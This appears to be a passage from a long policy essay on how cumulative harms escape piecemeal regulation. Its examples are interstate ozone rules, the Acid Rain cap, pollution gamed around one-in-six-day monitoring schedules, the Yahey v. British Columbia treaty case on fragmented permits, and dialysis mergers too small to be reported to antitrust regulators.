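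*Air Transport Rules*, a record kept by environmental lawyers at Harvard's EELP, follows the court cases. Judges in several regions suspended EPA's rejection of individual states' plans, which took those states out of the Good Neighbor Plan. In June 2024 the Supreme Court suspended the Good Neighbor Plan itself while the litigation continued, ruling that EPA had not adequately explained whether its cost assessment would still hold if some states dropped out. Any regional plan justified by adding up the effects of many states has this weakness, because opponents can challenge it one state at a time.

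EPA announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the plan. Its *Interstate Transport Plan Review for the 2015 Ozone NAAQS* (2026) ("NAAQS" stands for the national air quality standards) proposed to approve the states' own plans for Alabama, Arizona, Kentucky, Minnesota, Mississippi, Nevada, New Mexico and Tennessee. EPA now found that these states were not interfering with other states' efforts to meet the ozone limit. Bloomberg Government's *States Applaud EPA's Move to Approve Ozone Pollution Plans* (2026) reports that several states and industry welcomed the proposal. Environmental groups said it would reward states for being bad neighbours, according to a report carried by the San Mateo Daily Journal.

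As of summer 2026, EPA had not finalized the proposal and still intended to deal separately with the other states in the suspended plan. EPA's *Interstate Transport for the 2015 Ozone NAAQS* confirms that two earlier rules on interstate pollution, written for the 2008 ozone limit, continue to apply.

### A cap on the total

In 1990 Congress adopted the Acid Rain Program, which capped total sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants instead of setting a limit for each place. This method does not require anyone to trace the smoke. The goal was to bring annual emissions 10 million tons below their 1980 level. Under such a scheme, known as cap and trade, the government issues a limited number of allowances, and a company must hold one for every ton it emits. Companies that can cut their emissions cheaply can sell spare allowances to those that can't.

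A ton of sulphur dioxide uses up one allowance whether it leaves a 200-foot stack or a 1,000-foot one, so a company gains nothing from building higher. Splitting the emissions among more plants doesn't help either, as long as the cap covers them all. Officials don't have to prove which plant damaged which lake, but they do have to choose a safe total. Local limits are still necessary because the cap doesn't control where the pollution goes, and a cluster of plants could buy enough allowances to make the air nearby dangerous.

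According to EPA reports cited by GAO, measured levels of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ozone and particles in the air all fell between 1990 and 2008. Coal-fired generating capacity with scrubbers rose from about 87,000 megawatts in 1997 to 140,000 in 2008, when it made up 42% of the total. Officials and utilities attributed the spread of pollution controls to several regulations, including the Acid Rain Program and the 2005 interstate rule, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the cap. They may also understate that effect, because a company could comply by switching to lower-sulphur coal instead of installing a scrubber. In 2008 about 127 million people still lived in counties that exceeded at least one national limit, usually for ozone or particles.

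A cap on the total can apply to things other than pollution, such as the area of land that industry may disturb in part of British Columbia.

### Monitoring one day in six

Officials can also miss pollution because of when they measure it. To measure particles in the air, staff traditionally had to collect a filter from each site and analyse it in a laboratory. EPA estimated in 1993 that this cost about $41,000 a year at a site that sampled every day and $21,000 at one that sampled every sixth day. The agency let hundreds of sites use the cheaper schedule and published each year's sampling dates in advance.

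In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021), an economist at the University of Oregon, used a NASA satellite to investigate whether the air was worse when pollution monitors were off. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and estimates the particles in the air from their effect on sunlight. The study covered 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013.

The satellite detected 1.6% more particle pollution on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. Pollution was about the same on all five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the sixth, the monitored day. The gap was about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends, and nobody at a single site would have noticed it from one day to the next. Zou detected it by pooling hundreds of six-day cycles from more than a thousand sites.

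The working week cannot easily explain a six-day pattern, because the monitored day falls on a Monday in one cycle and a Sunday in the next. Zou also looked for the gap in places where nobody had a reason to game the schedule. It did not appear at sites that sampled every day, or around more than 800 sites that measured hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same six-day schedule, but had no legal limit to enforce. Zou then examined 490 cases in which a six-day site shut down. The gap was about 2.1% while the sites operated and disappeared after they closed.

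The gap was also larger when a county had more to lose. A county that breaks the particle limits faces stricter rules for its factories, and if the problem persists it can lose federal approval for highway projects. The gap was more than 7% when fine particles in the previous month exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the level of the annual limit, and there was no gap when pollution was far below the limit. If particles at ground level followed the same pattern as the satellite readings, a 7% gap would turn a true monthly average of 15.6 into a recorded average of about 14.7.

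Some local governments appear to have taken part. Many issue "Action Day" warnings when they expect bad air, asking residents to drive less and save energy. Zou found that warnings were 10% more likely to begin on monitored days. The difference accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, but it is the study's most direct evidence that anyone timed their actions to the monitoring schedule. Large gaps were also more common in counties where wood product manufacturers employed an unusually large share of workers. These factories ran at roughly 60% of capacity, so they may have been able to move work between days more easily than a coal plant that runs around the clock.

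After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days when it would have sampled and changed little on the others. This suggests that polluters had been cutting back on monitored days without making up for it later. The schedule therefore did not make the air dirtier, and may have made it slightly cleaner one day in six. The harm came from the misleading record, which could help a county avoid the stricter rules that its usual air quality called for.

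More frequent sampling seems to help. At sites sampled every third day, the gap was less than 0.3% and could have been due to chance, although Zou found signs of gaming at the ones far from a daily monitor. Random dates would be awkward for the staff who handle the filters, and any local government that knew the dates in advance might reveal them. Continuous monitors would measure every day, but Zou calculated that at the current pace they would not cover the whole fine-particle network until 2035.

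### Avoidance without secrecy

Volkswagen, which Zou mentions as a comparison, broke the law by programming cars to emit less during official tests. The power companies of the 1970s did not need to deceive anyone. Anyone could see a 1,000-foot chimney, and Georgia had set out its policy in a plan that EPA approved. In 1977 Senator Edmund Muskie complained that once polluters met minimal controls, the law encouraged them to build higher stacks instead of reducing emissions further. Tall stacks were a cheap way to meet a local limit, and companies could choose them without wanting acid rain in the next state.

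Intent is harder to establish in the monitoring study. The pattern is strong evidence that somebody was responding to the monitoring schedule, but Zou did not observe any factory's decisions and could not tell how much of the gap came from companies and how much from local officials. Much of this behaviour was probably legal. A sawmill may choose to produce less on a given day, and a city may ask people to leave their cars at home.

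An investigator looking for fraud might therefore have found nothing to report in either case. Section 123 and the Acid Rain Program avoid this problem because they do not depend on anyone's motives. To apply them, officials need only the dimensions of the building beside the stack and the tons of pollution the stack emits.

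## Industrial permits that together breached a treaty

A cap like the one on sulphur dioxide works only if somebody has the authority to set and enforce a total. In north-eastern British Columbia, nobody had that authority over the land. The province approved wells, roads, pipelines and logging one application at a time. In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), Justice Emily Burke of the Supreme Court of British Columbia ruled that these approvals had together breached a treaty with the Blueberry River First Nations, an Indigenous community near Fort St. John.

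Treaty 8 dates from 1899, and Blueberry's ancestors joined it the following year. It protects their right to hunt, fish and trap, and the Crown's negotiators promised that nobody would forcibly interfere with their way of life. The treaty also lets the government "take up" land for settlement, mining, lumbering and other purposes. It sets no limit on how much, but for decades there was so little industry that the lack of a limit hardly mattered.

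Blueberry's claim covers about 3.8 million hectares, slightly less than the area of Switzerland. Hamilton and Ettinger's *Blueberry River First Nation and the Piecemeal Infringement of Treaty 8* reports that between 2012 and 2016 the province authorized more than 2,600 wells there, along with more than 2,600 kilometres of roads, about 1,500 kilometres of pipelines and 9,400 kilometres of seismic lines (strips cleared to survey for oil and gas). Loggers also harvested almost 300 blocks of forest.

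### How a small footprint affects most of the land

By 2018, 85% of the claim area lay within 250 metres of a disturbance and 91% within 500 metres. According to an atlas that Blueberry commissioned in 2016, based mostly on the province's own data, industry had cleared or built on only 13% of the land, but 73% was within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance.

The gap is large because roads, pipelines and seismic lines are long and thin. A road 10 metres wide that runs straight across a square kilometre takes up 1% of it. With the land within 250 metres on either side included, the strip is 510 metres wide and covers 51%.

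In a 2012 letter to the province's oil and gas regulator, Blueberry gave reasons for also counting the land alongside industrial development. Roads and cleared lines cut across the routes that moose and other game follow, and make it easier for wolves to reach prey and for hunters from elsewhere to drive in. According to the federal environment department, a herd of boreal caribou has a 60% chance of sustaining itself if 65% of its range is undisturbed. Government reports from 2009 and 2010 suggested that 79% to 93% of the land one herd used within the claim area was already disturbed.

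The province objected that the maps exaggerated the damage. They included some wells and pipelines that companies had permission to build but hadn't built, and people can still hunt in a logged area as it grows back. The province's mapping expert, Ann Blyth, divided the claim area into small squares and found oil and gas features in 56% of them. An expert who had checked Blueberry's atlas used larger squares, five kilometres wide, and found oil and gas features in 91%. Blyth agreed in court that both figures were correct.

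Any such percentage therefore depends on the width of the strip or the size of the square, and cannot by itself show that people are unable to hunt. Burke accepted the 85% and 91% figures, but she also relied on evidence about wildlife and on Blueberry members' accounts of trying to hunt and trap in the territory. She noted that the province had never given Blueberry any different data.

### Two offices that relied on each other

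A company that wanted to drill needed two approvals. The Tenure Branch of the energy ministry sold the rights to the oil and gas underground. The BC Oil and Gas Commission, the regulator, then issued permits for work on the surface, such as clearing a site and drilling the well.

In April 2015 Blueberry asked the Tenure Branch not to sell rights in several areas it considered critical, including winter habitat for caribou. The branch replied that a sale could not infringe treaty rights because it did not authorize any activity on the land, and that the regulator would consult Blueberry if a company later applied for a permit. The branch sometimes attached a note about a First Nation's concerns to the rights it sold, but these notes weren't legally binding, and the official in charge knew of no evidence that the regulator used them.

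The regulator took the sale as a sign that the government wanted development in the area. Its witnesses said they had no power to limit development in order to protect treaty rights from cumulative effects. An officer who wanted to refuse a permit on these grounds would have had to refer the decision to someone more senior, because such a refusal was "unusual". The regulator had never refused a permit because of cumulative effects on Blueberry's treaty rights. Burke found that each office overestimated what the other was doing, which left "a gap through which Blueberry's rights have fallen".

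A different ministry handled logging permits. Its local managers said they could do little about treaty rights if an application fitted the plans in force, and they had never refused a permit for breaching those rights.

The Forest Practices Board, a provincial body, had reported in 2011 that methods for assessing cumulative effects existed, but that anyone who found a problem would have "no one to tell". Rachel Holt, an ecologist who sat on the board at the time, said at the trial that the analysis was quite simple. One official approved a block of logging and another approved a well, but nobody had the job of looking at the results across a whole region and deciding whether another well would be too many.

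### Projects that arrived in pieces

Norma Pyle, who ran the Blueberry office that answered applications, testified that a company might apply for one well and mention that others could follow on the same site, without saying how many or when. The regulator consulted Blueberry most thoroughly on the first application. It treated each later well separately and sent Blueberry a notice "for information only". A company could therefore build most of a large project under the lightest form of review.

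In August 2016 a company called Painted Pony applied to build a well site, an access road and a pit for digging out fill. It soon emerged that the company also planned a gas processing plant there. The regulator knew about the plant but consulted Blueberry only about clearing the land. Pyle called this "project splitting" in a letter to the regulator. She worried that once officials approved the clearing, they would treat that damage as already done and use it to justify the plant.

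The company's consultant had found no sign that the project would contribute to cumulative effects on any of the resources it checked. Pyle pointed out that the analysis did not mention the seven streams the access road would cross.

Blueberry also had very little time to assess the combined effects. The oil and gas regulator alone sent it hundreds of applications a year, and Pyle said the regulator normally wanted an answer within five working days. In December 2016 her office had three staff. One weekly list showed 45 open applications in just the zone closest to the community, and the office was also dealing with a large dam and changes to logging plans. A body that receives every part of a plan is well placed to add up the effects, but only if it has time left after replying to each part.

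### An alarm that could not stop anything

When Blueberry raised cumulative effects, the regulator usually referred it to a tool called Area Based Analysis, in use since 2015. The tool added the disturbance expected from a new project to the existing total for an area, then compared the result with a threshold. Local review lacks this kind of running total, but the tool had two serious faults.

The first was the size of the area over which old forest was measured. The threshold was 17%, the bottom of the natural range (17% to 33%), and the regulator applied it to the average over a unit of about eight million hectares, more than twice the size of Blueberry's claim area. If old forest covered a quarter of that unit, companies could cut down 640,000 hectares of it, all in one place, before the average fell to 17%. Blueberry's lawyers pointed out that loggers could fell every old tree in the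 claim area without crossing the threshold. Holt found one watershed where about 1% of the land was old forest and the tool rated its condition as normal.

Pooling data helps detect an outbreak that adds a few cases everywhere, but here the damage was concentrated in one part of the unit, and averaging it with forest hundreds of kilometres away made it harder to see. Blueberry repeatedly asked the regulator to measure old forest by watershed instead.

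The other fault was that crossing a threshold had no real consequence, so even a perfectly accurate tool would not have prevented the next permit. An official testified that crossing one led the company and the regulator to collect more information and carry out further reviews, but that there was no "hard stop".

### Years of warnings

The people affected knew what was happening to them, unlike the patients in the ice cream outbreak. The regulator knew too, and had commissioned one of the first studies. The Supreme Court of British Columbia reviewed a series of reports that the province had received before the case began.

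| Year | Who commissioned or supplied it | Area | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Oil and Gas Commission | 2,690 square kilometres within the claim area | Land with minimal human impact fell from 79% in 1950 to 43% in 1970 and 15% in 1998 |
| 2011 | Forest Practices Board | Kiskatinaw River watershed | Every measure of winter habitat for caribou was past the level of concern |
| 2012 | Blueberry | The area on which the regulator then consulted Blueberry | 66% disturbed |
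| 2012 | Blueberry | 5.6 million hectares, including the claim area | Industry had changed nearly 70%, counting land within 500 metres |

These reports cover different areas and use different measures, so they don't form a single trend. The 2003 study covered only about 7% of the claim area. But their findings were consistent. Burke found that the province had known of serious concerns for about two decades.

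From 2012 Blueberry wrote to the regulator, to ministers and to the premier. In 2013 it gave notice that it was ending its agreements with the province, largely because it saw no meaningful response on cumulative effects. The agreements had brought it over $18 million in seven years (all sums here are in Canadian dollars). The province usually answered that the regulator's tool dealt with the problem, or that a new framework for cumulative effects would. Officials had started work on that framework by 2012, but by the summer of 2020 they had finished only one assessment, for grizzly bears. The manager responsible said that the framework had not set any thresholds for acceptable change by 2014, and that it never does.

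Poor information played some part. Different departments kept records of roads, wells and logging in separate databases, so anyone counting the roads could miss some or count others twice. The province, several First Nations and industry did not agree on a combined map until 2018. But Blueberry had already produced a usable one from the same public data. The province acknowledged receiving it but did not respond to its contents.

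The province also had a financial interest in approving more wells. It collected royalties and ran programmes that encouraged companies to drill wells that would otherwise have been unprofitable. Burke wrote that delay benefited the province, which held all the power in the relationship. Blueberry knew about the damage but had no right to block the permits. It could comment on each one, but no official who received its comments could act on the permits' combined effect.

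### Getting a court to consider the total

Blueberry's legal position had a similar weakness. In 2005 the Supreme Court of Canada had said that a government taking up land under Treaty 8 infringes the treaty only if "no meaningful right" to hunt, fish or trap remains. As Hamilton and Ettinger explain, this made it practically impossible to win a case against any one project, because no single well or road would destroy the right, even though a series of lawful projects could.

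Blueberry sued over the combined effect in 2015. It asked the court to halt the sale of 15 timber licences until the trial, and the court refused. It then asked for a halt to all new industrial development in the territory, which the court also refused in 2017, partly because the province still had to consult Blueberry about each project. Blueberry also challenged a royalty agreement between the province and a gas company. The judge dismissed that challenge and said the main lawsuit was the best place to deal with cumulative effects. At the trial, the province argued that Blueberry should have challenged the individual decisions.

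Burke rejected this argument. She also read the 2005 test differently from the province. In her view, a court should ask whether people can still meaningfully exercise their rights, and a government infringes the treaty if it has significantly diminished their ability to do so. On this reading, a court can consider all the projects together. The trial took 160 days, and the judgment came six years after the lawsuit began. The province kept issuing permits, although in 2018 it agreed to temporary restrictions on oil and gas work in a few critical areas.

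### What has changed since the judgment

Burke declared that the province could no longer authorize activities that breached the treaty, but she did not cancel any permits. She suspended the declaration for six months so that the two sides could negotiate, and required them to create enforceable ways to assess and manage cumulative effects. They signed an agreement in January 2023. Bradley, Jones and Noble, lawyers at a firm that acts for Indigenous governments, report that four other Treaty 8 First Nations in the region (Fort Nelson, Saulteau, Halfway River and Doig River) also reached agreements with the province.

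Blueberry's agreement limits new disturbance of the land. Like the cap on sulphur dioxide, it removes the advantage of splitting a project. It also gives officials a new reason to refuse a permit.

The unit used to set a limit matters, though, because a limit that counts only cleared ground treats a road and a well site of the same area alike. A square well site of one hectare has about 31 hectares of land on it or within 250 metres of it. For a road 10 metres wide and a kilometre long, which also occupies one hectare, the figure is about 71. Planners can reduce the difference by putting new roads beside old ones and drilling many wells from one site. Modern horizontal drilling allows up to 40 wells per site.

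In May 2026 the province announced $283 million over ten years for restoration by seven Treaty 8 First Nations, an average of about $4 million a year for each nation. According to Bradley and colleagues, the money can pay for work on wetlands, fish habitat, threatened species and old industrial sites that no company has a legal duty to clean up, and for reviving languages and traditional ways of managing land. At the time of the trial, the regulator estimated that restoring the seismic lines alone in the north-east would cost about $500 million.

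Plants are another constraint. Companies often reseeded cleared land with timothy and clover, a non-native mix that Blueberry regards as invasive. The Canadian Press (2026) reports that in July 2026 Blueberry unveiled an orchard of native plants, which it says could help restore thousands of industrial sites.

It is too early to know whether the land and wildlife will recover. Under the province's definition, a seismic line or road does not count as restored until at least 100 years after the disturbance in lowlands and 35 years on higher ground, so a line cut through upland forest in 2015 could not qualify before 2050. A quicker test is whether companies are clearing less new land than before. The share of land within 500 metres of a disturbance would not show this well, because it had already reached 91% and most new projects would fall inside that area. Officials would need to track the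 area of cleared ground and the numbers of moose and caribou.

### How other courts treat the parts of a larger harm

In Commission v Ireland (case C-392/96, 1999), the European Court of Justice considered Irish rules that exempted projects below a certain size, such as peat extraction, from environmental assessment. The court ruled that a country may not set thresholds that exempt all projects of one type when their combined effects are likely to be significant. Otherwise, developers could avoid the law by splitting a project into parts. The ruling guarantees an assessment but not a refusal, so it would have helped Blueberry more with the gas plant at the Painted Pony site than with the combined effect of all the permits.

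The US Supreme Court took a narrower view in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County (2025). The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The court ruled that the federal board that approved the railway did not have to study the extra drilling the line might encourage or the refining of the oil elsewhere, because these were separate projects that the board did not regulate. The court also told judges to defer to agencies on how far an environmental study should reach.

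In neighbouring Alberta, the dispute has been about who may object at all. Only people who can show that an approval "directly and adversely" affects them have standing, the right to ask the province's energy regulator to reconsider it. Bennett Jones' *No Standing Without Specifics* (2026) describes a June 2026 ruling on an oil industry waste site. The site covers 1.08 hectares and is about eight kilometres from the largest reserve of the Fort McMurray 468 First Nation. The First Nation cited Yahey and argued that decades of oil sands development had brought its members' rights close to a tipping point. The Alberta Court of Appeal ruled unanimously that past development does not give anyone standing. Cumulative effects can make a harm more serious, but the objector must first show that the specific approval could affect them.

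According to Bennett Jones, which represented the company that won, the First Nation had submitted a general report on how development might affect its members, but no study of how they used the land near this site. Such a study might have been enough, since the test requires only a reasonable possibility of harm. But the First Nation would need similar evidence for every site it wanted to contest, and it might never meet the test if no single site makes a noticeable difference.

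The same regulator decided that the Athabasca River basin was not a person with standing to contest the renewal of an existing approval. Mondaq's *Alberta Energy Regulator Finds Athabasca River Basin Is Not a Person* explains that it would have rejected the request anyway, because the alleged damage came from the project as a whole and a full review of the project was beyond the scope of a renewal. Folster and Lethaby add that the regulator found the environmental concerns too general. If every renewal works this way, nobody reconsiders the whole project after its first approval, no matter how much the river has changed.

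These rulings are consistent with Yahey, because Blueberry sued the province for breaking a constitutionally protected promise rather than appealing against a permit. Few people affected by cumulative harm have a treaty to rely on. Two other Treaty 8 nations, Mikisew Cree and Athabasca Chipewyan, are now attempting a similar challenge in Alberta, arguing that the province's consultation system is unlawful partly because it covers only "site-specific" issues and leaves out cumulative effects. The Court of Appeal has allowed their case to go to trial, according to JFK Law's *Alberta Court of Appeal Confirms that Systemic Challenge to Provincial Consultation Regime*.

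### The case for narrow review

Courts and companies have good reasons to keep the review of each project narrow. Regional studies are expensive, and it makes little sense for the operator of a one-hectare waste site to pay for an analysis of fifty years of oil sands development that the next applicant would then repeat. Broad reviews also give opponents more to challenge. The study for the Utah railway ran to more than 3,600 pages and was still challenged all the way to the Supreme Court, which complained that lawsuits over such studies had delayed some projects and discouraged others.

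Responsibility is also harder to assign. A company applying to drill in land already full of roads may add almost nothing to the damage. If the regulator refuses that company after approving thousands like it, the last applicant is penalized for damage the others did. The officer who refuses it is also deciding how much industry the region should have, which is a political question. The Oil and Gas Commission's staff had some reason to say that the government should settle it.

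But that argument assumes the government does settle it. Narrow review of permits is reasonable if another body has set a total for the region, because an officer then only has to check how much of it is left. The Forest Practices Board recommended something close to this in 2011, with elected politicians deciding what to protect and scientists working out how development affects it. British Columbia kept the narrow review and postponed setting the total until a court forced it to act.

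In Canada, it is not always clear which government could make that decision. Provinces control most decisions about land and resources, while the federal government reviews some large projects under its Impact Assessment Act. The Alberta Court of Appeal found that law unconstitutional in 2026, as Global News' *Alberta Court of Appeal says Impact Assessment Act is still unconstitutional* (2026) reports. The court objected, among other things, that the federal government could stop a provincially controlled project because of even the smallest effect on a federal matter.

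## Dialysis takeovers too small to be reported

Unlike British Columbia's officials, who received every application but could not limit the total, American merger regulators can go to court to stop a harmful takeover of any size. But companies have to tell them only about the large ones. Dialysis companies could therefore buy their only rival in a town without the regulators noticing, and there is good evidence that patients' health suffered.

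### Why companies announce their mergers

The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. For decades, rivals got around it by negotiating quietly and combining their businesses before anyone found out. By then it was usually too late to separate them. Congress ended most of these "midnight mergers" with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. Companies must now notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department of a planned merger, then wait up to 30 days while officials review it. If the officials are concerned, they can demand more documents and, if necessary, sue.

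Most mergers are exempt from reporting because of their size. Legislators in the 1970s believed that only very large mergers could harm competition enough to merit scrutiny. Cleary Gottlieb's *2026 HSR Thresholds Announced* (2026) puts this year's basic threshold at $133.9 million, and at $535.5 million for certain deals between smaller parties. An exempt merger can still be illegal, but regulators have to find out about it some other way. Senator Philip Hart, a sponsor of the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, complained in 1975 that regulators relied on newspapers and might miss a merger if the Wall Street Journal did. Regulators still learn about small deals in roughly the same way.

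Thomas Wollmann, an economist at Boston University, calls the result "stealth consolidation" in *How to Get Away with Merger*. He studied dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Patients typically need three four-hour sessions a week and rarely travel more than 20 miles for them, so each facility competes only with others nearby. A facility is worth about $4 million, or 3% of today's reporting threshold. If a town has only two facilities, the owner of one can end local competition by buying the other.

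A new competitor may not arrive for years, because many parts of the country require new entrants to prove that the community needs more capacity. The health company Kaiser applied in September 2009 to open a facility on the Hawaiian island of Maui, where another company had a monopoly. After several appeals, Kaiser got the required certificate in June 2013.

Medicare, the public insurance programme that covers almost everyone with kidney failure, sets most dialysis prices, so a company without local rivals cannot easily charge more, but it can spend less on care.

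### Concentration in a town and in the country

Regulators usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. They square each company's market share, in per cent, and add up the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000. If companies with shares *a* and *b* merge, *a*² + *b*² becomes (*a* + *b*)², so the index rises by 2*ab*.

| Equal companies in the market | Share of each | Index before | Increase if two merge |
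|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 33.3% | 3,333 | about 2,200 |
| 2 | 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Under their 2010 guidelines, regulators presumed a merger was harmful if it raised the market concentration index by more than 200 points, to a level above 2,500. The average dialysis market in Wollmann's data was already at about 5,600.

How much a takeover raises measured concentration depends heavily on how the market is defined. Suppose a chain that owns 30% of the country's 4,500 dialysis facilities, all the same size, buys one more. The national Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises by 2 × 30 × 0.022, or about 1.3 points. If the chain already owned one facility in a town and bought the only other one, the local index rises by 5,000 points.

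### What regulators did about the deals

Wollmann's data cover about 4,000 changes in ownership of individual dialysis facilities from 1996 to 2017, only about half of which were reportable. The FTC prevented around 300 by requiring a divestiture, meaning the companies had to sell facilities in the affected town to someone else before the rest of the merger could go ahead.

Merger filings are confidential, so Wollmann had to infer which deals companies had reported. Because dialysis chains sell for a fairly steady price per facility, Wollmann could estimate each deal's value and compare it with that year's reporting threshold. The longer working paper, also called *How to Get Away with Merger* (Wollmann, 2020), checks the results against public notices and company filings. These sources confirmed that companies had reported 99% of the purchases that should have needed a report and fewer than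 1% of the rest.

For reported deals, the chance of a forced sale rose with the increase in local concentration. It was close to zero when the two companies did not compete locally and approached 90% when the deal would have left a very concentrated market. For exempt deals, the chance stayed near zero even when the purchase created a monopoly. Overall, exemption cut the likelihood of enforcement by about 90%.

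The FTC seems to have missed the exempt deals because nobody told it about them, rather than because it cared less about small deals. Among deals the agency knew about, Wollmann found no relationship between a deal's size and the chance of a forced sale after accounting for the deal's effect on concentration.

### What happened to the patients

Wollmann used an event study to test whether the exempt deals did any harm. This method tracks facilities before and after they changed hands, counting the year of each purchase as year zero. The outcomes were survival and hospitalization rates, adjusted for differences in patients' age, weight, kidney function and other characteristics.

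A new owner might change the care for reasons unrelated to competition, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. Wollmann therefore divided the purchases into those that would raise the local index by more than about 500 points and those that would raise it by less. If new management alone were responsible, patients' health should change about as much in both groups. He then compared the gap between the two groups among exempt deals with the gap among reported ones, where the FTC had blocked the worst purchases.

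After purchases that were exempt from reporting and sharply increased market concentration, annual patient survival fell from about 86% to 84%, and hospitalization rose from about 64% to 68%. Survival showed no such decline after reported deals.

Companies choose which facilities to buy, so the comparison is not an experiment. But patients' health had been stable before the purchases, which makes it less likely that the buyers had picked facilities already in decline. The working paper also found that care got worse at nearby facilities the buyer already owned. Because those facilities had not changed owners, the decline there is easier to explain by the loss of a competitor than by a badly handled takeover.

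### Estimating the value of universal reporting

Wollmann next asked what would have happened if companies had been required to report every dialysis merger. Answering this took a structural model, a set of equations for how patients, companies and regulators behave.

In the model, patients choose a facility by its distance, its quality (measured by survival) and its number of machines. Better care attracts new patients but raises the cost of treating existing ones. To maximize profit, a company improves care until the next small improvement would cost as much as it earns. Suppose an improvement would attract ten patients, eight from the facility across town. Once the company owns that facility too, the same improvement gains it only two patients and may no longer be profitable.

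The calculation assumes the FTC would have treated exempt deals as it treated similar reported ones. If the agency forced a sale in 40% of reported deals with a given increase in concentration, it would have done so in 40% of exempt deals with the same increase. The working paper also assumes that companies would not attempt a merger if the average chance of a forced sale were above 50%. Wollmann thinks the real cut-off is below 10%, which would mean more deterrence and larger benefits. The model holds prices and the number of machines fixed, though prices for privately insured patients might rise after a merger.

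Universal reporting from 1996 to 2017 would have produced an estimated $2.1 billion in benefits, nearly all from longer lives, and cost the government $10 million. The cost is low partly because companies would never have proposed many of the harmful deals. Initial reviews are also cheap. The FTC office that does them handled about 2,000 mergers a year across all industries on $3.5–6 million, or at most $3,000 each.

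These figures leave out the companies' own costs. The minimum filing fee was $45,000 when Wollmann wrote the working paper, more than 1% of the price of a single facility. But even if each of the roughly 2,000 exempt purchases had needed its own filing, the fees would have come to $90 million before legal costs, a small fraction of the estimated benefits. The conclusion would reverse only if the model were badly wrong, at least in dialysis.

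### Studies that found less harm

Other research on dialysis mergers has reached different conclusions, partly because it asked different questions. In 2016, Cutler, Dafny and Ody examined mergers between national chains and found no meaningful effect on quality. Wollmann found the same and argues that because these deals were large enough to be reported, the FTC had removed the harmful parts.

Erickson, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Hospitalization and Mortality Among Patients Initiating Dialysis With Hemodialysis Facility*, followed about 175,000 people who started dialysis between 2001 and 2015. Mortality fell by 9.1% at facilities that chains bought and by 11.3% at nearby ones that did not change hands, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was much wider where chains bought independent facilities, with mortality falling by 8.5% and 20.3% respectively.

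That design is better at detecting the effects of new ownership than of lost competition, because the nearby facilities had also lost a competitor. But the gap for independent facilities narrowed when Erickson and colleagues compared them with facilities in areas without an acquisition. If lost competition caused most of the harm, one would expect the gap to widen. However, their sample mixed reported deals with exempt ones, and many of the purchases may have had little effect on market concentration.

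Mahajan, Rubli and Garrido (2026) pose the most direct challenge in *The Effects of Dialysis Firm Consolidation on Patient Health*, which studies 856 mergers by comparing counties with and without them. Mortality rose by 0.7 percentage points, or 4%, in the year of a merger. They propose that this happened because companies closed some of the facilities they had bought, and displaced patients had to find a place elsewhere. Treatment fell by about five sessions per patient that year. Hospital stays later fell by about a quarter of a stay per patient over five years, as weaker facilities closed and better ones opened.

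Their central estimate is that the early deaths cost $3.5 billion and the later gains were worth about $700 million, so the mergers did more harm than good. But they found that the change in concentration did not predict the effect on health. If they are right, a regulator who looked only at the concentration index would often stop the wrong deals. Their result does not quite refute Wollmann's, because they sorted mergers by whether the parties were chains or independents, not by whether the FTC had notice. Averaging harmful exempt deals with reported ones that the FTC had already remedied could hide the pattern he found. It is still unclear how the mergers caused harm, but on either account somebody should have reviewed these deals beforehand. Mahajan and colleagues suggest reviewing how many facilities an area has and requiring plans for moving patients.

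### A threshold based on price

Health officials could not detect the contaminated ice cream in most states because each had only a few extra cases. A dialysis takeover, by contrast, is obvious to people in the town where it happens but almost invisible to federal regulators. Congress set the reporting threshold by the value of the deal, which is a poor measure of its effect on the people who live nearby. Regulators review a $200 million merger between chains in different regions, even though it might leave every patient with the same choices as before, but not a $4 million takeover that creates a local monopoly.

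Local reviewers could have caught some of these deals. Nurses, kidney doctors and patients would often know that the town's two facilities now had the same owner. Minnesota's attorney general undid a very small transaction in the only dialysis case not brought by the federal government. The FTC has also prosecuted exempt mergers elsewhere in health care, and Wollmann thinks insurers often alerted it. Dialysis patients had less reason than insurers to know that a sale might be illegal, or whom to tell. Complaints also tend to arrive after the deal has closed, and a former FTC commissioner estimated that investigations of closed deals take twice as long.

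The deaths would have been much harder to notice than the monopoly. An average facility treats 39 patients, of whom five or six die in an ordinary year. A 2-percentage-point fall in survival adds less than one death. That increase has a standard score of about 0.3, the same as in the hypothetical districts with three extra cases of salmonella. People in the town could have reported the takeover, but researchers needed national records to find out how such takeovers affected patients.

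A better rule would give the regulator the local facts with little paperwork. The economist Fiona Scott Morton has proposed a short form for small deals that lists the companies' lines of business and the postcodes where they operate. Officials could use it to spot deals between dialysis companies in the same town without reading thousands of pages. Chicago Booth's *How to Speed Up the Next Medical Breakthrough* describes two of Wollmann's ideas: setting a different threshold for each industry or having the states investigate smaller deals.

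### Deals kept small and deals done in series

There is little evidence that dialysis companies deliberately kept deals below the reporting threshold. If they had lowered prices to avoid reporting, an unusual number of deals should sit just below the threshold, and Wollmann found no such cluster. Buyers could also have split the acquisition of a rival into smaller purchases, as companies in British Columbia split applications for wells and gas plants. But only about 10% of the purchases came from partial sales of a company, so Wollmann thinks splitting is unlikely to explain his results. In about 20 cases, however, one large chain sold a single facility to another, and these sales raised local concentration disproportionately.

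The law forbids structuring a deal to avoid notification. When Wollmann wrote, fines for doing so could exceed $42,000 a day. Regulators also pursue firms that fail to file properly. According to Robinson's *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (2026), a proposed $250 million penalty against the investment firm KKR over alleged filing violations faces a court deadline on 22 December.

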